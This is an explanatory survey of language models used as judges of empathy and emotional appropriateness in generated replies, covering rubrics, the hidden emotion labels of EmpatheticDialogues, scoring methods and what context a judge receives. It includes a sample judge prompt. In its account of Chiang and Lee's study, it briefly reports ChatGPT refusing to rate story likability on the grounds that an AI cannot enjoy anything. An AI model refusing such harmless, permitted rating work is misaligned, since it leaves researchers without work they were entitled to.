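# Language models as judges of empathy and appropriateness in generated replies, and the effect of hiding emotion labels from the generator

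## How a language model comes to score another model's reply

A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that responds to text by writing more text. People now tell these models about their bereavements, quarrels and promotions, and developers want to know how well the models reply. A reply without errors can still sound cold, or sound warm but miss what the person was upset about. To measure such qualities, above all empathy and appropriateness, researchers often have a second language model read the reply and score it.

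This line of work treats empathy as a property of a reply's wording. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) study the act of acknowledging a person's emotions and experiences and responding to them sensitively, and deliberately exclude empathy as a trait of the writer. With this narrower definition, researchers can use one scale for replies from both people and machines.

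*Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* (Rashkin, Smith and colleagues, 2018) introduced EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of about 25,000 short conversations between paid online workers. In one of them, a speaker opens with "I finally got promoted today at work!" A language model might reply with congratulations and a question about how the speaker plans to celebrate, and a second model, told to rate empathy from 1 to 5, might give the reply a 4. The model that wrote the reply is the *generator*, and the model that scored it is the *judge*. The judge works from a *rubric*, which consists of written questions, scale points and scoring rules. The dataset also labels the conversation with an emotion word, "proud", which does not appear in the opening message. This word is the *gold emotion label*, and the meaning of the 4 depends on whether the judge was given it and whether the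 generator was.

Human raters can replace the judge, and researchers often check a judge's scores against human scores. Kumar and colleagues distinguish *experts*, who have training in communication, from *crowdworkers*, lay people who do small paid tasks on sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. A third kind of rater is the *recipient*, the person the generator was answering, who knows best whether the reply felt understanding but often can't be reached. In *Multi-dimensional Evaluation of Empathetic Dialogue Responses*, Xu and Jiang (2024) had third parties rate how empathetic customer-service messages would seem to the customer. They acknowledge that third parties may get this wrong and that customers' own feedback also has biases.

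### Why counting shared words fails

Automatic scoring is older than model judges. The earlier method compares a generated reply with a *reference reply*, one acceptable answer that a person usually wrote, and counts the words they share. The best-known measure of this sort is BLEU, which dialogue researchers took over from machine translation. For every length n up to N (usually four), BLEU takes Pₙ, the share of the n-word sequences in the generated reply that also occur in the reference. It then combines these shares:

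BLEU-N = b × exp(β₁ log P₁ + … + β_N log P_N)

The weights β are usually equal, and b lowers the score of replies that are too short. Because the formula adds logarithms, a reply that shares no four-word sequence with the reference gets zero on BLEU-4, no matter how many single words match, unless the researcher applies smoothing.

Someone answering a friend has much more freedom than a translator, because the source sentence fixes the content of a translation. In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) describe a speaker who proposes going to see a movie. The reference reply turns the idea down and asks for something active, while the generated reply agrees and mentions a film about Turing. Both are reasonable, but they share no words, so the generated one scores 0. The promotion message presents the same problem. The grudging answer "Great, congrats to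 you, I suppose" shares a third of its words with the reference "Congrats! That's great!", while "You must be so pleased" shares none.

Liu and colleagues also compared BLEU with human ratings of how appropriate each reply was. BLEU-4 had a rank correlation of 0.34 with the ratings on Twitter conversations, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation. On technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system, the correlation was 0.12, which could be due to chance. Two halves of the human rating pool correlated with each other at about 0.95, so disagreement among raters does not explain BLEU's low correlations.

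BLEU hardly tracks empathy either. In *MoEL*, which describes a system for empathetic replies, Lin, Madotto and colleagues (2019) reported BLEU only as a point of reference. Their simplest baseline had the highest BLEU score (3.02, against 2.90 for MoEL) but the lowest empathy rating from people (3.32, against 3.44). These gaps are too small to show that BLEU favors less empathetic systems.

General-purpose models made the mismatch plainer. *Towards a Multidimensional Evaluation Framework for Empathetic Conversational Systems* (Sesagiri Raamkumar and Loh, 2024) compared four systems built for empathetic dialogue with newer language models. On a BLEU scale from 0 to 1, the specialised systems scored between 0.024 and 0.027, and GPT-3.5 scored 0.009. Yet a judge that looked for behaviours such as consolation and perspective-taking rated GPT-3.5 best overall. The judge was also GPT-3.5, so that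 finding proves little on its own. GPT-3.5's BLEU score was low because BLEU rewards resemblance to the crowdworkers who wrote the dataset's conversations, which the specialised systems had learned to imitate. By late 2025, papers commonly gave BLEU's shortcomings as a reason for using a model judge. *Empathic Prompting* (2025), for example, cites the failure of BLEU and similar measures to capture tone and emotional alignment.

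### From human raters to model judges

For years, then, researchers had to ask people to get a credible empathy score. Rashkin and colleagues had 221 US crowdworkers rate replies on scales for empathy, relevance and fluency, in sets of ten, with at least 100 ratings for each model. Such ratings take money and time, and another laboratory cannot easily repeat them. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, point out that the same raters are hard to recruit again, and that those who return will probably answer differently, having already done the task.

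Chiang and Lee proposed giving a language model the same instructions, sample and question that a human rater would get, and they present this as the first proposal of its kind. The model writes an answer in free text, and a few simple rules extract the rating from it. Chiang and Lee tried this on short stories, 200 written by people and 200 by GPT-2, an early language model, and hired three certified English teachers as the experts. Teachers and models rated each story from 1 to 5 on grammar, cohesion, likability and relevance.

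The two strongest models in the test, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, rated the human stories higher on average, as the teachers did. Two weaker models showed no clear preference. Agreement on individual stories was weaker, with rank correlations between text-davinci-003 and the teachers ranging from 0.12 to 0.43 depending on the quality rated and who had written the stories. ChatGPT sometimes declined to rate likability because an AI cannot experience enjoyment, a problem that could arise with any subjective score. Chiang and Lee regenerated these responses until they got a number.

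A month later Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, made a systematic study of the practice under the name it still has (LLM stands for large language model). They describe three forms:

- **Pairwise comparison:** the judge picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models under test.
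- **Single-answer grading:** the judge gives one answer a score. This is cheaper, but the scores may shift when researchers change the judge model.
- **Reference-guided grading:** the judge also receives a reference solution, which Zheng and colleagues used for mathematics problems.

The score of 4 for the promotion reply is an example of single-answer grading, which recurs in empathy studies. Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. This was a strong argument for model judges in general, but it is weak evidence about empathy because MT-bench, one of their two tests, has eight question categories, ranging from creative writing to coding, and none covers emotional support.

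Qian, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *Harnessing the Power of Large Language Models for Empathetic Response Generation*, soon applied the idea to EmpatheticDialogues. They had three annotators score replies to 100 conversations, described the cost and time of such work as enormous, and tried GPT-4 as a substitute. They concluded that it had the potential to replace human evaluators. In Xu and Jiang's tests, however, GPT-4 with a written prompt did relatively poorly at recognising empathy in dialogue, and smaller models they had trained on labelled examples did better.

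Later models have replaced every judge named so far, but using language models to score replies has become routine. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) reports on 8,930 emotional-support replies that two judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, each scored on nine dimensions. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to mark empathic tactics in nearly 3,000 generated replies and in human replies. In both studies, the judges were models that had not written the replies, a precaution missing from the GPT-3.5 comparison above.

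### Where the hidden label comes from

Rashkin and colleagues built EmpatheticDialogues to test whether a system can recognise a conversation partner's feelings and answer accordingly. They hired 810 US workers and put them in pairs. Each worker first chose one of 32 emotion words, such as "surprised", "proud", "apprehensive" or "faithful", and described in one to three sentences a situation in which they had felt that way. The pair then had two short chats. In each, one worker, the *speaker*, talked about the situation they had described, and the other, the *listener*, responded. Chats could run from four to eight messages but averaged 4.3, so a typical listener wrote about two.

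Workers could choose an emotion word freely only in the first few rounds. After that, newcomers had to pick from the three words that workers had used least so far, and returning workers from words that they themselves had seldom used. This kept the 32 emotions close to balanced. The chosen word is a *first-party label*, since it comes from the person who wrote the messages and not from an outside reader. But the worker picked the word first and then looked for a memory to fit it, so the label describes the remembered situation, and the opening message may convey only part of that. Rashkin and colleagues note that a conversation may bring in further emotions, and that some labels, such as "afraid" and "terrified", are close enough to merge.

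The listener saw only the conversation, not the speaker's emotion word or the written situation. Rashkin and colleagues applied the same restriction to the models they tested, which took the listener's part and received only the earlier messages. The stated purpose was to imitate a normal conversation.

In the promotion example, the rule withholds the detail that the speaker had tried "so hard for so long" to get the promotion. This detail is in the written situation but not in the opening message, and the listener's first answer was plain congratulation. After the speaker added that they had been trying for a while, the listener wrote that they should be proud. A generator that replies only once, to the opening message, cannot respond again after learning more.

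One variant in the study puts an emotion word in front of the message, so that the model's input becomes "proud I finally got promoted!" A classifier predicts this word from the text, so the model still doesn't see the gold label, which is the emotion the speaker chose.

In Rashkin and colleagues' design, the generator does not see the emotion label, but they do not say whether the human raters saw it. Their design is therefore known to meet only the first condition of the full *hidden label* problem that arises later, in which the generator lacks the label and the judge has it.

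Later work continued to hide the emotion labels from the generator. Lin and colleagues used the labels to train MoEL but hid them at test time to evaluate, in their words, the "empathy" of the model. Li, Li and colleagues (2020) did the same in *Knowledge Bridging for Empathetic Dialogue Generation*. They explained that earlier emotional-dialogue systems were given a label for the emotion the reply should express, whereas a human listener can infer what the speaker feels. On this view, inferring the emotion is part of the skill being tested.

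Researchers kept the rule after moving on from small specialised systems. *Empathy Level Alignment via Reinforcement Learning for Empathetic Response Generation* (2024) describes a generator that works from the conversation alone. The generator's prompt in *TOOL-ED* (2024) even states that the speaker has an emotion label and a situation, both "invisible to Listener". *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) still uses the dataset, taking opening messages from it to study how a small Llama model produces replies.

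### Four ways to distribute the label

Whether the generator sees the label and whether the judge sees it are separate decisions, and researchers have combined them differently.

Many judges score replies without any label. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026), GPT-4o scores counselling replies from 1 to 5 using the user's message and the reply. In *ES4R* (2026), which covers spoken dialogue, GPT-5 reads the conversation and the reply and returns a score from 0 to 10.

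Tests of voice assistants often give the judge the emotion label. The judge's prompt in *VocalBench* (2025) includes the emotion label of the question, while the assistant under test receives the spoken question. *VoiceAssistant-Eval* (2025) and *Reflecting Twice before Speaking with Empathy* (2026) use similar prompts, with one field for the user's emotion and another for the emotion of the reply.

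*Sympatheia* (2026) gives both the assistant and the judges a target emotion, which specifies how the assistant should respond. The spoken questions in its human evaluation are neutral in tone, so without this label the assistant would have little indication of which emotion to respond to. The judges are twenty people rather than a language model, and they see the emotion before rating how well each reply fits it.

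The remaining arrangement, in which only the generator has the label, has no equally clear example. The older emotional-dialogue systems come closest, but their label was for the emotion of the reply, and they were evaluated on whether the reply matched it. The arrangement is still useful for comparison, because a judge without the label can score replies from generators with and without it.

| Arrangement | Generator sees the label | Judge sees the label | Example |
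|---|---|---|---|
| Label to neither | No | No | *ES4R* |
| Label to the judge only (hidden label) | No | Yes | *VocalBench* |
| Label to the generator only | Yes | No | Older emotional-dialogue systems, in part |
| Label to both | Yes | Yes | *Sympatheia*, with human raters as judges |

"Sees" here means that the input contains the emotion word. A generator without the word may still have evidence of the emotion from the message, a shaking voice or the answer to a question it asks. An emotion that the generator could infer or find out from such evidence is a *recoverable emotion*, and a hidden label may or may not name one.

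## Rubrics and prompts for scoring empathy and appropriateness

A judge can only score what its rubric describes, and rubrics define empathy differently. The word can refer to a trait of a person, to something a text expresses (*expressed empathy*), or to what the recipient feels on reading it (*perceived empathy*). Kumar and colleagues set the trait aside partly because asking whether a language model has it leads to a dispute about words. Any rater can find expressed empathy in the reply, but a bereaved person can read a reply full of sympathetic phrases and still not feel understood. A model judge has only the text, so to score perceived empathy it must predict a stranger's reaction.

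Psychologists also separate cognitive from affective empathy. *Cognitive empathy* is working out what another person feels. Definitions of *affective empathy* vary more. *From Encoding to Generation* defines it as producing a response that suits the other person's state, while *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) uses an older definition, resonating with the other person's feelings. People can have one kind of empathy without the other. Someone may recognise distress and offer no support, or respond emotionally with little idea of what is wrong. Replies to the promotion message can differ in the same way. "You sound proud of yourself" identifies a feeling, while "Yay, wonderful news!" joins in with it.

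Many studies of written replies apply this distinction through EPITOME, a framework that Sharma and colleagues published in 2020 for peer support on mental health forums. It has three mechanisms. *Emotional reactions* express warmth or concern, *interpretations* communicate an understanding of the person's experience, and *explorations* try to learn more. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, maps emotional reactions to affective empathy and interpretations to cognitive empathy, but explorations have no counterpart. *Detection != Reliable Control* states that its cognitive score represents communicating an understanding of someone's experience, which is more than recognising the emotion. A generator that produces the word "proud" has recognised the emotion but may have done little else, and a gold emotion label also covers only recognition.

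### Two meanings of appropriateness

Appropriateness may simply mean staying on topic. In the human ratings for EmpatheticDialogues, the "relevance" question is "Did the responses seem appropriate to the conversation? Were they on-topic?"

The other meaning of appropriateness is emotional fit. In *Sentipolis* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a judge assesses whether the emotion in a message has the right valence (pleasant or unpleasant) and intensity for the situation. In response to news of a promotion, "I'm so sorry to hear about your promotion" has the wrong valence, while "This is the greatest thing anyone has ever achieved" has the right valence but is far too intense. A score for staying on topic would miss both mistakes. A study that reports only "appropriateness" could be measuring either relevance to the topic or emotional fit.

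Fu and colleagues wrote their rubric for simulated characters in a small virtual town, so it treats negative emotion as appropriate after an insult and penalizes excessive politeness. The same rubric would reward a customer-service assistant for replying angrily to an insult.

*EmoLLM* (2026) combines empathy and appropriateness in a single score from 1 to 5 for "empathic appropriateness", which covers warmth, validation, a non-judgmental attitude and the fit between the support and the user's needs. Because one score covers all four qualities, a warm reply that offers the wrong kind of help may get the same score as a cool reply that offers the right kind.

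### What the questions ask of a rater

Kumar and colleagues compared four frameworks question by question: EmpatheticDialogues, EPITOME, Perceived Empathy and their own Lend an Ear. Perceived Empathy comes from a study in which 501 people described a personal situation and received a written reply. Lend an Ear is for chats in which participants supported a partner with a workplace problem. Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) built a fifth framework, MentalAlign-70k, in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* Human experts with psychiatric training and four model judges score replies to 1,000 counselling messages on seven attributes.

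| Framework | Scale | What the questions cover | What the rater has to assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmpatheticDialogues | 1–5 | Understanding of the speaker's feelings; relevance; fluency | The text, with one broad question on empathy |
| EPITOME | 0–2 | Emotional reactions; interpretations; explorations | What the text communicates |
| Perceived Empathy | 1–7 | Whether the recipient would feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen; emotional support; practical advice; the writer's effort | Mostly the recipient's feelings, plus two behaviours and the writer's effort |
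| Lend an Ear | 1–5 | Validating emotions; encouraging elaboration; paraphrasing; unsolicited advice; turning to oneself; dismissing emotions | The supporter's behaviour |
| MentalAlign-70k | 1–5 | Guidance; informativeness; relevance; safety; empathy; helpfulness; understanding | The text, and its likely effect on the user's distress |

A rater can answer some of these questions by pointing to a sentence, such as whether the supporter asked the partner to say more. Others require the rater to guess, such as whether a reply "would make the discloser feel understood" or how much effort the responder put into it. The effort question is especially awkward when a model wrote the reply. Kumar and colleagues found that experts agreed more on questions with clear markers in the text, such as advice or follow-up questions, and less on whether a reply showed understanding. Experts still agreed fairly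 well on effort, perhaps because they took length and detail as signs of it.

The EPITOME question is whether the response communicates an understanding of the seeker's experiences and feelings. Lend an Ear frames understanding as a specific behaviour, requiring the supporter to "use paraphrasing to demonstrate their understanding". That gives the rater something definite to look for, but a supporter who shows understanding through one well-chosen question gets no credit for it, and one who merely repeats the partner's words might get full marks.

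The frameworks also conflict over advice. In Perceived Empathy, practical advice is a form of support, while Lend an Ear counts unrequested advice as a fault. For MentalAlign-70k, Badawi and colleagues give the top score for guidance to a reply with specific steps the user can take. A reply that gives an exhausted employee three ways to rest could therefore score very well on MentalAlign-70k and badly on Lend an Ear. Both positions are defensible, since people often write to a counselling service for advice and a listening exercise has another purpose. But scores from the two are not interchangeable.

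Labels for groups of questions don't carry over from one rubric to another either. Badawi and colleagues put guidance, informativeness, relevance and safety in a "Cognitive Support Score", and empathy, helpfulness and understanding in an "Affective Resonance Score". The EPITOME mapping, by contrast, places understanding with cognitive empathy. Badawi and colleagues define understanding as how accurately the reply reflects the user's emotional experience, which a rater who has only the user's message must infer from it.

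### The parts of a judge prompt

A judge prompt turns a rubric into instructions for a model. Most published prompts for this purpose contain some version of the following parts.

Kumar and colleagues begin by telling the judge that it is an expert in empathic communication. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tell the judge to consider only empathy, and they use separate prompts for tone, relevance and ethical content. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) uses one prompt for each EPITOME mechanism, and its judge, GPT-5-mini, returns only a 0, 1 or 2.

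Kumar and colleagues supply a long guide built around seven short exchanges. In one, a person says they are too drained for yoga, and the supporter urges them to push themselves. The guide explains why this reply sounds as if the supporter isn't listening, and suggests a better one. In these examples, good support means validating feelings before offering solutions and asking permission before giving advice. All seven exchanges are about distress, which suits the study because Kumar and colleagues took only conversations about negative emotions from EmpatheticDialogues. The guide would be of little use for scoring replies to good news, such as the promotion message.

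A definition can also specify what does not count. Fu and colleagues list things the judge should not reward, including generic sympathy, flattery, unsolicited therapy and empathy that gets in the way of a practical request. The list also includes "mind-reading", meaning claims about emotions that the text does not support. Under this rule, an unsupported guess about the speaker's feelings gets no credit, even if it is correct.

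An anchor describes what a particular score means. Badawi and colleagues anchor all five points on the scale for each attribute. For empathy, a 1 means no emotional acknowledgment, a 2 means a brief one, and a 5 means that the reply fully acknowledges and validates the person's feelings. Deng and colleagues use a ten-point scale on which 5 and 6 mean acceptable but minimal empathy, and a score of 7 or more requires added warmth, attunement or reassurance. They write, "Polite acknowledgment alone does not justify 7+."

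The rule seems sensible because current models are nearly always polite. Four of the five chatbots in the study averaged below 7 for empathy, and GPT-4o averaged 7.4. But Deng and colleagues did not run the prompt without the rule, so its effect on the scores is unknown.

Raters can still disagree when a rubric defines its scale points only with adjectives. Kumar and colleagues describe a supporter who asked a lonely person, "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?" All three experts called this a weak exploration because it was superficial and left the work to the person seeking help. A crowdworker called it strong, the highest score. A sample reply for each scale point would probably have helped more than the words "weak" and "strong".

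A rubric also needs a rule for messages without emotional content. Fu and colleagues assign a neutral score in these cases, such as 5 out of 10, which pulls a system's average towards the middle. Deng and colleagues let the judge answer "N/A" for ethical guidance and engagement when these do not apply, but their empathy prompt does not include this option.

The prompt needs to make clear which words the judge is scoring. Deng and colleagues give the judge the whole dialogue and ask it to score each chatbot turn and the conversation as a whole. In *EmoLLM*, the judge also reads the user's next message, which may show how the user received the reply.

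**Reasoning.** *EMPA* (2026) requires the judge to quote the dialogue and connect each quotation to a definition in the rubric, much as a trained human coder would. Deng and colleagues ask for a justification of at most 30 words. The order of reasoning and score also matters, because language models write from left to right. Fu and colleagues' output template puts the reasoning before the scores, while those of Deng and colleagues and of Badawi and colleagues put the explanation after the score. An explanation that follows the score can help a person check it but cannot have influenced it, unless the judge model reasons privately before answering, as many now do.

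Kumar and colleagues ask the model to return only a number. The others mostly ask for JSON, a structured text format that a program can read reliably.

### An example prompt

The example prompt below combines these parts for a judge that has no emotion label. Nobody has compared its scores with human ratings.

```
Someone has shared an experience, and you will score one reply to it.
Score only the reply. Ignore who or what may have written it.
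```

EMPATHY: the words of the reply show care for this person and an
understanding of what they are going through.
1 = ignores or brushes aside what the person feels
2 = offers a stock phrase that would suit almost any message
3 = responds to the right feeling but to none of the particulars
4 = connects the feeling to something the person said
5 = as 4, and also shows why the event matters to this person

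EMOTIONAL FIT: the feeling in the reply suits the situation.
1 = wrong kind of feeling, such as pity for good news
2 = right kind, but much too strong or too flat
3 = right kind, slightly too strong or too flat
4 = right kind and strength
5 = as 4, and also catches any mixed feelings in the message

When scoring a reply for empathy and appropriateness, the judge should rely only on the conversation provided. A reply should get no credit for naming a feeling that the conversation doesn't support, and it should not lose points for asking about a feeling that is unclear. Length should earn no credit, nor should advice unless it was requested. If the conversation has no emotional content, the judge should give null as the score.

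CONVERSATION SO FAR
{conversation}

REPLY TO SCORE
{reply}

For each quality, copy the words that matter most, give a reason in
one sentence, and only then give the score. Return only this JSON:
{"empathy": {"quote": "", "reason": "", "score": 0},
 "emotional_fit": {"quote": "", "reason": "", "score": 0}}
Replace each 0 with a whole number from 1 to 5, or with null.
```

With this rubric, the grudging "Great, congrats to you, I suppose" should get about a 2 on both scales. "You must be worn out after working so hard for this" contains a correct guess, but nothing in the opening message supports it, so the judge should give no credit for it. A judge given the speaker's written situation might rate the same reply as perceptive.

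### Single scores or pairwise choices

Qi (2026), in *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation*, used pairwise comparison to test a new system against an older one on 500 items from EmpatheticDialogues. The judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, gave separate verdicts on empathy, relevance, coherence, informativeness and overall quality. Qi left out the reference reply so that the judge would not favour its wording. The judge compared each pair twice, once in each order, and a system won only if the judge preferred it both times. This rule contributed to high tie rates, from 38% for overall quality to 66% for informativeness.

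Pairwise judging can be more accurate than scoring each reply on its own. *MENLO* (2025), which had judges assess how native-like replies sounded in 47 languages, reports that pairwise judging beat single scores by up to 18.0% at identifying the better reply. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), single scores shifted with the language of the text, while judges' accuracy at picking the better of two replies stayed fairly stable.

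*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) points the other way. When researchers prompted models to rate texts on qualities such as political grandstanding, single scores tended to work better and cost less. To get a score for each text from the pairwise choices, the study used the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns every text i a strength sᵢ such that

P(i beats j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ))

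A text whose strength is one unit higher than another's should win about 73% of the time.

The results may conflict because the tasks differed. The *MENLO* judges compared two answers to the same prompt, whereas the social-science study had to place separate texts on a common scale. A researcher who wants to know which of two generators answers the promotion message better is closer to the *MENLO* case. To find out whether either answer is good, the researcher needs to score each one separately, because the better of the two may still be poor. None of the three studies measured empathy, so this is a guess about how their results transfer.

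Choosing between replies also gets harder as they become more alike. *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) had two models judge the empathy of replies to patients. The two judges' rankings agreed closely when a physician's reply was compared with a model's, but less so when both replies came from models, which is now the usual comparison. As a compromise, Fu and colleagues have the judge read two conversations together but score each separately. This gives the judge a point of comparison, but a conversation's score may depend on which other conversation it is paired with.

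### One overall score or several

*A Comparative Multidimensional Analysis of Empathetic Systems* (Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2024) surveys 21 systems and criticises the habit of giving each a single empathy score. One system may be good at expressing concern and another at reflecting what the person means. An overall score hides this difference, as does an overall preference between two systems.

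In Deng and colleagues' study, which model scored higher depended on the quality being rated. Emotional-LLaMA-8B, a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with further training on emotional-support data, scored higher than the original on empathy (6.81 against 6.47) but lower on ethical guidance (6.38 against 6.58). Their averages over all four dimensions were almost identical, at 6.98 and 7.00. The result also depended on the question in Qi's comparison. The new system won clearly on relevance, by 29.8% to 18.2%, while the older one was slightly ahead on empathy, by a margin that could be chance.

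Raters may answer several questions in nearly the same way, so separate scores may not measure separate qualities. Putting each question in its own prompt, as Deng and colleagues do, at least keeps earlier answers out of the judge's context, but it multiplies the number of model calls.

Splitting the score also doesn't help with a fault that can't be seen in a single reply. Lee and colleagues imagine a program that answers every message with either "I'm happy to hear that" or "I'm sorry to hear that", depending on the message's sentiment. Raters who each see one exchange would find the replies empathetic, relevant and fluent. The repetition becomes obvious only over several turns, so a rubric has to cover whole conversations to catch it.

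### Averaging over the scale points

A judge that must answer with a whole number gives many replies the same score. G-Eval, a method that Yang Liu, Dan Iter and others introduced in 2023, gets finer scores from the judge's probabilities. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the judge first writes its own list of evaluation steps. The researcher then reads off the probability p(s) that the judge assigns to each scale point s as its next word, and computes

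score = Σ s × p(s) / Σ p(s)

where both sums run over the scale points, here 1 to 5. The division is necessary because some of the probability may fall on words that are not scores.

Suppose the judge assigns these probabilities to two replies to the promotion message, with the remaining 0.10 in each case on other words:

| | p(3) | p(4) | p(5) | Most likely score | G-Eval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
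| Reply A | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 4 | 3.4 / 0.9 = 3.78 |
| Reply B | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 4 | 3.8 / 0.9 = 4.22 |

The two replies would tie under ordinary grading, but Reply B has the better weighted score. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) applies the same calculation to a longer scale, from 0 to 100. If a judge assigns 60% probability to "30" and 40% to "40", the score is 34.

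The evidence for averaging is fairly good. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that the weighted mean was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons, and *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* reported gains on at least two of its datasets. The method requires access to the judge's probabilities, which not every provider offers. Averaging also makes scores more precise without improving the rubric, so a judge that confuses politeness with empathy will still do so.

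### Sample ratings and step-by-step reasoning

Researchers often add sample replies with their scores to the prompt (*few-shot* prompting) or have the judge reason in writing before it answers (*chain-of-thought* prompting). Neither reliably improves the judge's scoring. In *MENLO*, sample ratings helped judges choose the right score when they scored replies one at a time, but hardly improved their ability to tell which of two replies was better. The samples can also pull the judge's scores towards the scores shown in the prompt.

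Written reasoning can make probability averaging less effective. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* reports that judges scoring by the weighted mean did better without written reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons. A likely reason is that a judge that has just written reasoning in support of a 4 puts nearly all its probability on 4, which leaves little to average.

The most direct evidence on empathy comes from Kumar and colleagues, who compared chain-of-thought prompts with prompts containing three sample ratings. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and measured agreement with experts. Chain-of-thought prompts gave lower agreement in 16 of 18 combinations of model and question on Lend an Ear, but higher agreement in 18 of 27 on Perceived Empathy and 8 of 9 on EmpatheticDialogues.

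One possible explanation is that samples show a judge what counts as paraphrasing or self-focus, while reasoning helps it infer how a recipient would feel. But conversation length could explain the pattern just as well, since the Lend an Ear conversations are much longer, with a median of 385 words against 226 for Perceived Empathy and 75 for EmpatheticDialogues. Each framework contributed only 50 conversations, so some of the individual differences are probably noise. All three judges are also several generations old, so a researcher using a current model would have to repeat the comparison on their own rubric.

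## What the judge should be shown, and whether that includes the emotion label

The example prompt gives the judge a conversation, a reply and a rubric. A researcher using EmpatheticDialogues could add the speaker's written situation, the gold emotion label, the human listener's real answer, or a score from an earlier judge. In experiments on other kinds of text, extra information often helped, but some additions that looked useful made judges less accurate.

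### The conversation so far

A judge that sees only the reply can't assess whether "Congratulations!" is appropriate, because the speaker may have described a promotion or a funeral. Adding only the speaker's latest message isn't enough, because the judge will miss it when a reply asks about something the speaker has already explained.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measured how much missing context weakens judges' ability to find errors. The texts came from seven public datasets that included a way to check correctness. A "blind" judge read a text without the material the text had to be consistent with, such as the article behind a summary, and an "informed" judge read both. The model, the rubric and the rest of the prompt stayed the same.

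Their main measure for several of these comparisons is *balanced accuracy*, which averages two shares:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of faulty items flagged + share of sound items left alone)

A judge that flags everything gets 1 for the first share and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, no better than guessing.

Three judges assessed 1,100 claims that a document either supported or did not. They scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Claude Opus 4.8 cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest judge but did about as badly as the others without the document. Using a more expensive judge for empathy probably won't make up for leaving out the message being replied to, either.

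Extra material helped much less in dialogue. In a test for factual errors, the blind judge already saw the dialogue history, and adding background knowledge raised balanced accuracy only from 0.614 to 0.639.

Mixing the right source with two to ten unrelated documents lowered the share of errors the judge found by only 2 to 5 percentage points, which suggests that some small talk in a long conversation should not matter much. Giving the judge passages that belonged to another question did more harm, raising its false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. If a data-handling mistake pairs replies with the wrong conversations, the result may look like harsh scoring rather than an obvious fault.

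Showing the judge messages that come after the reply requires more care. The judge in *EmoLLM* sees the user's next message, which could show that the reply was hurtful. It could also mislead the judge, because people say thank you for unhelpful replies, and a later message may reveal facts that the generator could not have known.

### The written situation

A judge shown the written situation, which says how long the speaker had worked for the promotion, could mark down the reply "That was quick!" The opening message alone does not contradict that reply. The same detail could also lead the judge to penalise plain congratulations for not mentioning the years of effort.

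The situation description can also reveal the emotion label, since *EmpatheticDialogues* speakers often wrote with their emotion word in mind. In one example from *Perspective-taking and Pragmatics for Generating Empathetic Responses Focused on Emotion Causes* (2021), the label is "grateful" and the situation is "I was grateful when my mother visited me for my birthday." In the chat itself, the speaker says only that it was their birthday and their mother came to surprise them. A judge shown this situation also sees the label, even if the prompt has no field for it.

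Researchers sometimes withhold the situation from the judge because it can reveal the intended emotion. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), a judge sorted a model's description of an emotion into one of 15 categories without seeing the scenario, so it had to rely on the description. An empathy judge, by contrast, needs to know what happened. In EmpatheticDialogues, the opening message usually covers that, and it is also what the generator was given.

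### A reference reply

A reference reply shows the judge what a good answer might look like. It could help the judge notice that a generated reply skipped the main point, or that one short question would have been better than a paragraph of comfort. But the judge may treat the reference as the only good answer.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak tested this on summaries of news articles, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. Human annotators had already marked which sentences contained factual errors. The judge looked for the errors under four conditions:

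| What the judge saw with the summary | Faulty sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| The article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| The article and a reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |
| A reference summary only | About 95% | 85% | 0.552 |

Without the article, the judge objected to nearly everything. Showing it the article stopped most of these false alarms, but showing it a correct human-written summary brought many of them back. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak suggest that the judge compared the summary it was judging with the human one, which is easier than searching the article, and flagged true sentences that the human summary omitted. They did not test this explanation directly. The finding comes from one dataset and one judge, though two further runs gave almost the same scores.

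References had the opposite effect on questions with a single correct answer. The judge scored 0.645 with neither background knowledge nor a reference, 0.852 with the knowledge, and 0.919 with the reference instead. Part of this advantage arises simply because a correct answer repeats the reference. With the reference, the judge also caught slightly more of the wrong answers, 88% against 85%.

A reply to a distressed person is more like the news summary. Suppose someone writes that their father has died. One friend might ask what he was like, another might offer to come round, and a third might just say how sorry they are. If the reference reply asks about the father, the judge may mark down the offer to come round for not asking a question, even though nothing in the message requires one.

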